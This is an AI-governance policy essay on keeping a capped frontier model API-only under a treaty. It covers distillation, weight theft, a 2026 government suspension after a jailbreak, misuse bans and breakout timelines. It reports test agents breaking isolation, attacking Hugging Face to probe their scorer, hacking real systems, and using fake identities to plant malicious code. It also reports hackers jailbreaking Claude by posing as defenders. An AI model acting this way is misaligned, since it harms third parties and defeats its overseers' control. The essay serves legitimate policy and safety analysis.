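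Inspectors would find it hard to detect distillation, because a small training run on answers bought from another model looks like any other small training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none can independently check whether someone has used distillation to get around a threshold.

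### Stolen weights

Theft of the weights would immediately end M's lead over whoever had the file. RAND, an American research institute, published the standard study in 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and set out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and many insiders, and the fifth the best-resourced states when they make a theft a top priority. They judged that any company would need years of work and help from government security services to reach the fifth level.

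Developers have set lower security targets. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it aimed to prevent theft by criminal groups and most employees, but not by states that specifically target the company or insiders with unusually broad access. This fits with Bengio and colleagues' doubts about the strongest attackers. None of these judgements implies that an ordinary criminal group could steal M.

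Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a major developer's servers, but two well-known leaks involved copies that the developer had handed out. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model. Unlike private licensing, the API-only rule would prevent such leaks, because nobody outside the host would have a copy to pass on.

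The lack of confirmed thefts is only weakly reassuring, because breaches can stay secret for a long time. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, though not weights, and the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. Thieves also want more than weights. According to Axios, a former Google engineer was indicted in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets about the chips and software behind Google's data centres to two Chinese companies. An API-only rule can't prevent someone from using stolen methods to train a strong model within the cap.

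A file as large as M's is not much of an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and at half a byte each, a common way of storing them, they fill 1.4 terabytes. That is slightly more than sixteen H100s can hold, so a stolen copy would not quite fit on the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues leave unmonitored. However, newer chips with the same speed have more memory, and about ten of Nvidia's H200s would be enough. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to defend against training runs scattered over many small sites, and the same limit would make stolen models harder to hide.

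The paper also explains why tighter security after the cap might come too late. Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model over thousands of chips and saves dozens of intermediate versions, so somebody may have taken a copy before any inspector arrived. A developer could also smuggle out its own weights, far more easily than an outsider could. An agreement could require the host to account for every copy, but inspectors would have to rely on the host's own account of the period before the agreement began.

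A cap would make M more tempting to steal. Today, a government that wants a model like M can train one or wait half a year for an open model that matches it. Under a cap of 10^24, it might have to wait two to four years, and stealing the weights would be the only quick way to get such a model. A state that stole M would probably keep it to itself, so L would stay the same for everybody else and the host's safeguards would still stop amateurs. If a thief posted the weights online, L would fall to zero worldwide.

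## Incidents and shutdowns involving hosted models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Both were unavailable worldwide for two weeks, and the public waited 19 days to get one of them back.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was for the public. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Fable 5's classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

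Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

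An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

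The order seems to have been intended to keep Anthropic from having the model out. When Amodei told Lutnick on a call that evening that it had this effect, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter post by thezvi.

#### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that a bypass that unlocks a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. A senior official interviewed by Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI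 models*).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a product over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry, because every company's safeguards have such gaps. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

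Officials and Anthropic's source also disagree about how much warning the company had. Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while the source describes a phone call that set a deadline but gave no details.

The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The company later gave eight other models the exploit task from Amazon's report, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight produced the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research.

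The government's best counter-argument is that a test on easy, known flaws doesn't establish what the same bypass would have produced against a difficult target. thezvi suggests how to settle this, which is to take real software with a flaw that only Mythos had managed to exploit, and see whether someone using the bypass on Fable does better than someone using a weaker model. Nobody has published such a test. (thezvi doesn't think that Amazon had found a jailbreak at all, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued afterwards.)

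Other motives may have played a part. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Tom's Hardware cited a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the story to a brief incident weeks earlier.

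#### How the models came back

Commerce reopened access in stages. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but international Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

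Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. In return for the release, Anthropic promised to look for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and report malicious use to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

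### What the shutdown showed about control

Users lost all access to Fable 5 less than five hours after Lutnick's letter. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them, and the letter would not have ended access to the model.

A pause of this length prevents little misuse, however. In the formula for avoided misuse, people carry out b × U acts of misuse a month while a model is hosted. With b at 0.2, a pause of nineteen days, or about 0.6 of a month, prevents about 0.125 U, which is half a percent of the misuse that public weights would allow over 24 months. If a universal jailbreak had pushed b close to 1, the pause would have prevented about 2.6%. A pause is more valuable for the repairs it allows, since cutting b from 0.2 to 0.1 over a six-month lead would prevent 0.6 U. Fable 5's repair probably prevented much less than that, because the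 technique it blocked gave users nothing they couldn't get from other models.

Anthropic could not exclude people by nationality because it had no record of its users' citizenship, so it had to treat an order against foreigners as an order against everyone. It does block access by location from inside China, and it quickly cut off a foreign telecommunications company when the government asked, according to Herrera and Nolan. But its location rules are also easy to get around. Three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A treaty that let only some countries' citizens use M would therefore require hosts to check passports. Lists of approved organisations, like the one Commerce used in June, are more practical, but they leave out nearly everybody.

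#### One government held the switch

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) emphasise in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States acted without notice or published criteria, and at first without exceptions for allies. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop mid-task and usually had no claim against Anthropic, because the company was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one, according to reports quoted by thezvi, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

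Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, paid for its own system, Galileo. Companies may have begun doing something similar in June. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and setting up open-weight models on other hardware.

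If so, frequent use of the switch could weaken the API-only rule. Customers who fear losing M have a reason to pay for open-weight models, and better-funded open models would match M sooner, which would shorten L. Neither the rule nor the switch works on those models once they are public.

A treaty could apply the 30-day emergency procedure from the draft by Scher and colleagues to shutdowns. One official could then switch M off at once, but keeping it off for more than 30 days would require both American and Chinese consent. The whole Fable episode would have fit within that period. The procedure would also give M's customers some idea of what to expect, though they would still need a fallback for those 30 days.

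#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's authority for the order was doubtful because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is the kind of access the API-only rule allows. American export law does treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

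Harvard Law Review published a related criticism that Commerce might have had a case for controlling particular dangerous outputs, but Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models themselves. Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether open-weight models had the same abilities and what criteria Commerce would use for restoring access. More than 100 security experts signed an open letter organised by Stamos, whom SC Media quoted as saying that such models were "not uniquely good" at hacking. The signatories also wanted companies to have time to fix problems before enforcement, according to Defense One (2026).

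Anthropic never took the order to court, so no judge has ruled on the issues it raised. A treaty rule that keeps M's weights on the host's servers doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop M from running there. Negotiators would have to write that power in separately, along with conditions for turning M back on. They would have little to copy, since Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully specifies when operation may resume.

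Governments also influence hosts informally. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the government's request, though it protested. The government's leverage rested on voluntary agreements. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

Hosts and governments often don't stop harmful systems even when they could. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from all kinds of AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the legal authority to stop systems that caused informational, economic or social harms, and the technical means to stop autonomous agents and systems that caused physical harms. Reported incidents are a skewed sample because systems stopped early are less likely to cause newsworthy incidents.

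### Misuse that hosts caught

Hosts ordinarily deal with misuse by closing accounts. Anthropic publishes reports on the cases it finds. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's summary, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards in each case, and passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. The Next Web describes the cyber cases as cheaper versions of existing attacks.

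An earlier Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% (about 560) had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Such intelligence is a benefit of hosting, since a publisher of weights could not compile it. Police and other companies can use it even after the attackers have moved on.

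#### How late the bans came

The best-documented case is from September 2025, when Anthropic detected hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state. They had built a framework around Claude's coding agent and got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. The hackers broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

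The ban came too late for those victims, but it may have protected others on the list. The hackers lost the use of Claude, at least on those accounts. They kept their framework, which was largely open-source software, and could have connected another model to it. Nobody has reported whether they did.

Anthropic's figures also don't show whether banned users came back under other names. If a new account requires only an email address and a payment card, a determined group can return the same day. The ban still disrupts the group's work, and each return gives the host another chance to recognise its methods.

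#### What the host doesn't see

Reports like these can't provide a value for b, because they include only the misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic has described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if Claude had only 100 million users, 832 banned accounts would be about one in 120,000. Misuse could be that rare, or Anthropic could be missing most of it. Anthropic would have found 83% of the malicious accounts if it missed 168 that did similar harm, and 10% if it missed 7,500, but the published report would be the same in both cases.

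Only one case in Anthropic's September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This may mean that the strongest safeguards worked, which would fit with FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak for Fable 5, but it is only weak evidence. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 65 of the 274 days that the report covers, and most criminals don't need the strongest model to write a phishing email or ordinary malware. Attackers who did get round Fable 5's safeguards would also be the hardest to catch.

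Providers choose which cases to publish. A company has reason to describe an attack it stopped but little reason to describe one it learned about from the victim. It may also gain from making its model sound formidable. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI developers, who constantly need investors, mix product releases with alarming announcements about the technology's dangers. The published cases could therefore make the models seem either more or less dangerous than they are.

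The reported cases don't show how much worse the harm would have been with public weights. Anthropic could not have found the September 2025 hackers in its logs or banned their accounts. The hackers would have had to pay for and run their own hardware, but that is a small problem for a state. Comparing reported cases would make open models look safer, because no host monitors and reports how people use downloaded models.

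### Open models and resold access

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

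These attackers didn't need to steal weights or, as far as the account shows, use an especially strong model. The API-only rule does nothing to stop those who used open models, because the ability they wanted was already public, so L was zero in the formula. A rule covering M could prevent only attacks that need something M can do and open models can't, and the agency's finding suggests that those were a small part of the autumn's incidents. That could change with a model much stronger than the ones attackers can download.

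Resold access is a different problem because the model stays on its host's servers. A reseller opens accounts in bulk, or obtains other people's, and sells access to them to customers the host would have turned away. The host sees the reseller's account but may never learn who is using it. This defeats checks on who may use the model, as well as bans on individuals, since a banned person can buy access again through another reseller.

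But a buyer of resold access is still much more constrained than someone with a copy of the weights. Each request passes through the host's filters, and when the host fixes a jailbreak, the fix applies to the reseller's customers too. Closing one reseller's account can also cut off many attackers at once. Resale therefore raises b, but not to 1, unless the account being sold has special permissions.

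The accounts that hosts reserve for vetted defenders are probably the ones to worry about, because one of them would be worth far more to an attacker than an ordinary login. In April 2026, unauthorised outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach, Tom's Hardware reports. The number of approved organisations, each with employees who can lose a password, was also growing fast. Anthropic started with 12 partners and added about 40 more companies. By June it had given the government a list of 111 further organisations, then expanded that list by about 50, according to Herrera and Nolan.

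A treaty could require hosts to know who their customers are, as banks must, and to act against resale. For ordinary accounts, this would inconvenience honest users somewhat, and resellers could still hire people with clean records to open accounts. These rules would be easier to enforce for the few hundred organisations with special access, where the host can require approved devices and monitor each account closely.

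### Attacks by models during their developers' tests

Some alarming incidents in 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. These figures come from an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, summarised by Perez. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

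Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that press accounts of models "going rogue" distract from OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and rely on inadequate isolation.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its models between 30 July and 9 September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It classed the behaviour as misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Meta has reported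 that one of its models hacked another company, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes similar breaches by Google's Gemini.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident while testing other companies' models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to persuade its maintainer. The Institute doesn't think anyone was harmed.

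An API-only rule wouldn't have prevented these incidents, since the developers hadn't released the models' weights. Staff or approved testers were running the models with safeguards off, which the rule allows. Checks on ordinary customers wouldn't have helped either. Hosting did make the incidents easier to investigate, because OpenAI could identify its own agents and outside investigators could study what the agents had done. If the agents had run on downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it.

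A rule for M would need to cover the host's internal use of it as well as its sale. The Institute's own remedies are a reasonable start. It now wants testers to justify any internet access, watch tests as they run, block actions outside the task, and design every test assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions. Hosts could apply the same measures when their staff use M as an agent, since a mistake there can reach other companies' systems just as easily.

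## Financial and computing data on continued scaling

The API-only rule limits who may hold M's weights, but not what M earns or how the host spends the money. One objection is that this leaves intact the business of scaling, which means making AI more capable by putting more money and computation into it. A host that continues to sell M keeps its income, chips and researchers, and it still wants a better model. Only the cap limits how it can build one, so the strength of the objection depends on how much capability money can buy without a training run above the cap.

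### Revenue and spending in 2026

Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026, a newsletter commentary on the prospectus). OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion a year, according to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Landymore, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). That is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI adds subscription income to a yearly projection of recent usage. Together the two companies are at roughly $117 billion a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) had them at $100 billion by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

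Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so nearly all of its income from models comes from hosted access. An investors' website, inter.capital, lists three sales channels (the API, contracts for reserved capacity, and subscriptions), with the API the largest. Customers don't receive the weights through any of them.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Negotiators who want developers to support a treaty therefore have a strong reason to choose the looser reading of the rule, which counts approved cloud data centres as part of the host.

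Anthropic also told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation. If the share was the same in the third quarter, it was worth between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion that quarter. A host that enforced its own rules perfectly would lose that money, so a treaty shouldn't leave enforcement entirely to the host.

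Data centres cost far more than the models bring in. Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Without SpaceX, the group spent over $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg total cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*.

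Much of this spending is hard to cancel. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion (Mowshowitz's count is nearer $800 billion), with minimum payments it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. But many of its customers pay by usage and can leave at any time. If a cap took effect next year, Anthropic would still be paying for chips it had planned to use for training, and it would want to use them for whatever the agreement allowed. However, either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

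### Where the money would go under a cap

A verified cap prevents larger training runs, but training runs are a small part of what a developer spends on compute. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At half the peak rate, M's 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, so M would have accounted for about 1.5% of that. A run ten times larger would cost $1.1 billion, about what Anthropic took in every six days in the third quarter of 2026.

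The rest of the budget pays for serving customers, experiments, and training runs that don't end in a product. A cap would leave most of this spending legal unless it also limited research, and the money it freed would probably go to the same uses.

#### More inference per task

A model often does better on a hard problem if it works longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. If that holds for M, a host could spend 100 to 1,000 times as much on a task and get roughly the result that a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would give at the normal price. A task that normally costs ten cents would then cost $10 to $100. That is too expensive for editing an email but cheap for finding a flaw in a bank's software.

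The trade goes further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. The same ten-cent task would then cost $10,000 to $100,000, which few problems are worth. The paper warns that the trade works only within limits, and that its estimates of compute savings rest on experiments not designed to measure them.

Hosting gives some protection against dangerous uses that need heavy inference. *The Closing Window* suggests that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters may be able to produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters. A thief running M on thirteen chips could give it long tasks, but not thousands of them at once.

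Monitoring clusters is of little use if no rule applies to what runs on them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice. All three start from the compute used in training, and none imposes duties on inference. The comparison covers only three regimes, and the American order has been revoked and the British code is voluntary, but they are the main examples of this approach. The drafts that permit inference on old models have the same gap.

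Controlling how ordinary customers use inference looks technically possible. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that working commercial technology already exists for fifteen. But none held up against a state that was running the model itself, which is the case a treaty between governments has to address.

#### Further training of M

Post-training is another outlet, and its size depends on the limit that negotiators choose. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* finds that general performance improves measurably, by about 2%, once fine-tuning uses 14.4% of a model's original training compute. It therefore recommends that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a threshold only when it exceeds 15%. For M, 15% is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 cap on a new model. The 10^23 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues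 is 150 times lower than the 15% limit.

The paper proposed the 15% line for reporting rules, not for a ban, so it isn't to blame for the mismatch. Its examples of fine-tuned models also date from 2021 and 2022, before developers began to get large gains in reasoning from post-training. A treaty that used the 15% figure would give M's host room to upgrade M substantially.

#### M as a researcher

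Better algorithms would be worth more under a cap, because they would be the main legal way to build a better new model. The host can also use M to help find them. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Other developers presumably think much the same.

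Scher and colleagues would restrict such research, and they think the restriction is enforceable partly because few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview these researchers, and whistleblowers could come forward. Neither method would help much if M did the research. If each copy of M fills thirteen chips, 100,000 H100s can hold about 7,700 copies, each handling many requests at a time. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate the work.

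An agreement could still let inspectors read hosting logs to see what the host's own staff ask M to do. Under the draft, inspectors would also check that training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods, so a host couldn't use a new algorithm in a large run without showing it to them. But the host could try the algorithm in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody monitors, and keep the result for later.

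Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and that let governments block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait addresses internal use more directly than an API-only rule does, but it only delays that use. Under a cap, the company would still use M to develop better algorithms after the 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the other measures to bind the whole industry.

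### Distilling M into a model outside the rule

A host can also distil M into a smaller model, the student. Unlike competitors who do this through an API, the host doesn't have to evade quotas and bans. It can train the student on the probabilities that M gives to every possible next word, which carry more information than the one word a customer sees.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that a student can match a model trained with up to about ten times as much compute. In the best case, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP would match M, and one trained with 10^24 would match an ordinary model trained with 10^25. Epoch AI's Anson Ho more cautiously estimates a saving of several times but probably not ten, which would leave the students somewhat short of those models.

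The student would be a new model below the cap, so the API-only rule wouldn't apply to it. The host could license the student's weights to a bank or post them on a public website. It already has a commercial reason to make such a student, because small models are cheaper to run. The host could then comply with the rule by keeping M API-only, while most of M's abilities were available for download. In terms of the formula, the host itself would have ended M's lead, perhaps within months.

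Negotiators could close this loophole in principle. The paper recommends that regulators allow for a reduction of up to ten times when they count the compute behind a reused model. A student trained on M's answers would then have to use less than 10^24 FLOP to stay under a 10^25 cap. Aguirre's method, which adds M's own compute to the student's, would ban the student. A simpler remedy is to extend the API-only rule to anything the host trains on M's outputs. The host runs M, trains the student and keeps records of both, so inspectors could check it more easily than a foreign competitor that buys answers through resellers. Small runs would still be hard to police, since useful distillation can take less than 10^22 FLOP.

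### How quickly serving chips could train a new model

A host needs many chips to serve M to the public, and it can also use those chips to train models. At 989 TFLOP/s each and 50% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They would take about 5.6 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 23 days to reach 10^26.

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
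|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 chips to perform 10^24 FLOP implies twice this speed, so an efficient cluster might need only half as long. A large host would also not find 100,000 chips a lot. At $2 an hour per chip, Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 would have paid for about 420,000 H100s all year. The $3.1 billion a month it may end up paying SpaceX would pay for about 2 million.

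A host, or the government behind it, could therefore break out of the agreement quickly. Leaving lawfully would be much slower, because the draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters. Inspectors in the data centres would probably notice a switch from serving to training, but that alone wouldn't stop it. Other governments would have about three weeks to respond to a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips, and no time for a 10^24 run.

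The table exaggerates the danger in some ways. A breakout needs prepared data, working code and staff willing to take part, and a new model needs months of further work before it is very useful. The networks that connect serving chips may also be too slow for training, which, unlike serving, needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly. An agreement could therefore limit the connections between serving clusters. *The Closing Window* predicts that these network limits will matter less as developers get better at training across scattered sites.

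A host also already has M, so it would gain nothing by training another model exactly like it. Negotiators should worry about a breakout that follows years of research with M's help. If the host had secretly found algorithms nine times more efficient, equivalent to two years' progress at threefold a year, it could use 100,000 chips for 23 days to train a model that would otherwise take 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

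It is debatable how much of this should count against the API-only rule. If governments sealed M, its customers would move to the best model under the cap and keep many of the same chips busy. The short breakout time comes from letting the chips exist. Scher and colleagues considered this objection to their draft. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and chip factories, but they kept the chips to preserve the use of today's AI, and rely on inspection and a willingness to enforce the agreement. *The Closing Window* describes a harsher fallback for governments that stop trusting the monitoring, in which they switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would also end hosted sales.

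### What hosted sales do for the cap

The main reply to the objection is that a cap may never happen without hosted sales. Political acceptability is part of why *The Closing Window* would permit inference on existing models and why Scher and colleagues left the chips in place. On this view, income from M has to be allowed so that companies, customers and governments will accept a limit on all models after M.

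Revenue figures lend the argument some support. By Fried's account, nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and half of the Fortune 500 pay at least $100,000. A treaty that deleted M would turn all these customers against it. It would also alarm investors, who are already nervous. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of concern about the cost of data centres. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia".

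Customers could probably accept a cap if they kept M, but investors are harder to satisfy. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, by Landymore's figure, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much because they expect growth, much of which depends on better models. OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests what might happen without them. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, 20% below the company's hopes, but didn't fall. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and Landymore both link the slowdown to a weak new model. Under a cap, no rival could draw customers away with a much larger model, so revenue might hold up better than OpenAI's did.

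A company with flat revenue can survive if its costs fall, and a cap would cut some of them. Anthropic already had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, and it would have to cut much more than its largest training runs to break even. The reply is therefore more convincing for customers and profitable hosts than for shareholders or companies borrowing against future models.

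*The Closing Window* also makes the main argument on the other side, which is that dependence on AI grows with use, and the companies that profit from it gain money and influence they can use to lobby against restraint. The paper expects company leaders to be especially hard to persuade, because the job attracts people who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain from building it. Companies may also use AI in their lobbying. The paper cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit its critics. A host that sold access to M for ten years under a cap could spend the income on getting the cap lifted.

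The same paper recommends continued use and warns about its effects, which is consistent as long as the models are not catastrophically dangerous. Dependence on M is different from dependence on progress, since a business that has built its work around M has good reason to fight M's withdrawal, but the cap doesn't threaten anything it already has. The hosts would like to train something larger, but the cap protects them from new competitors, and some may come to like it.

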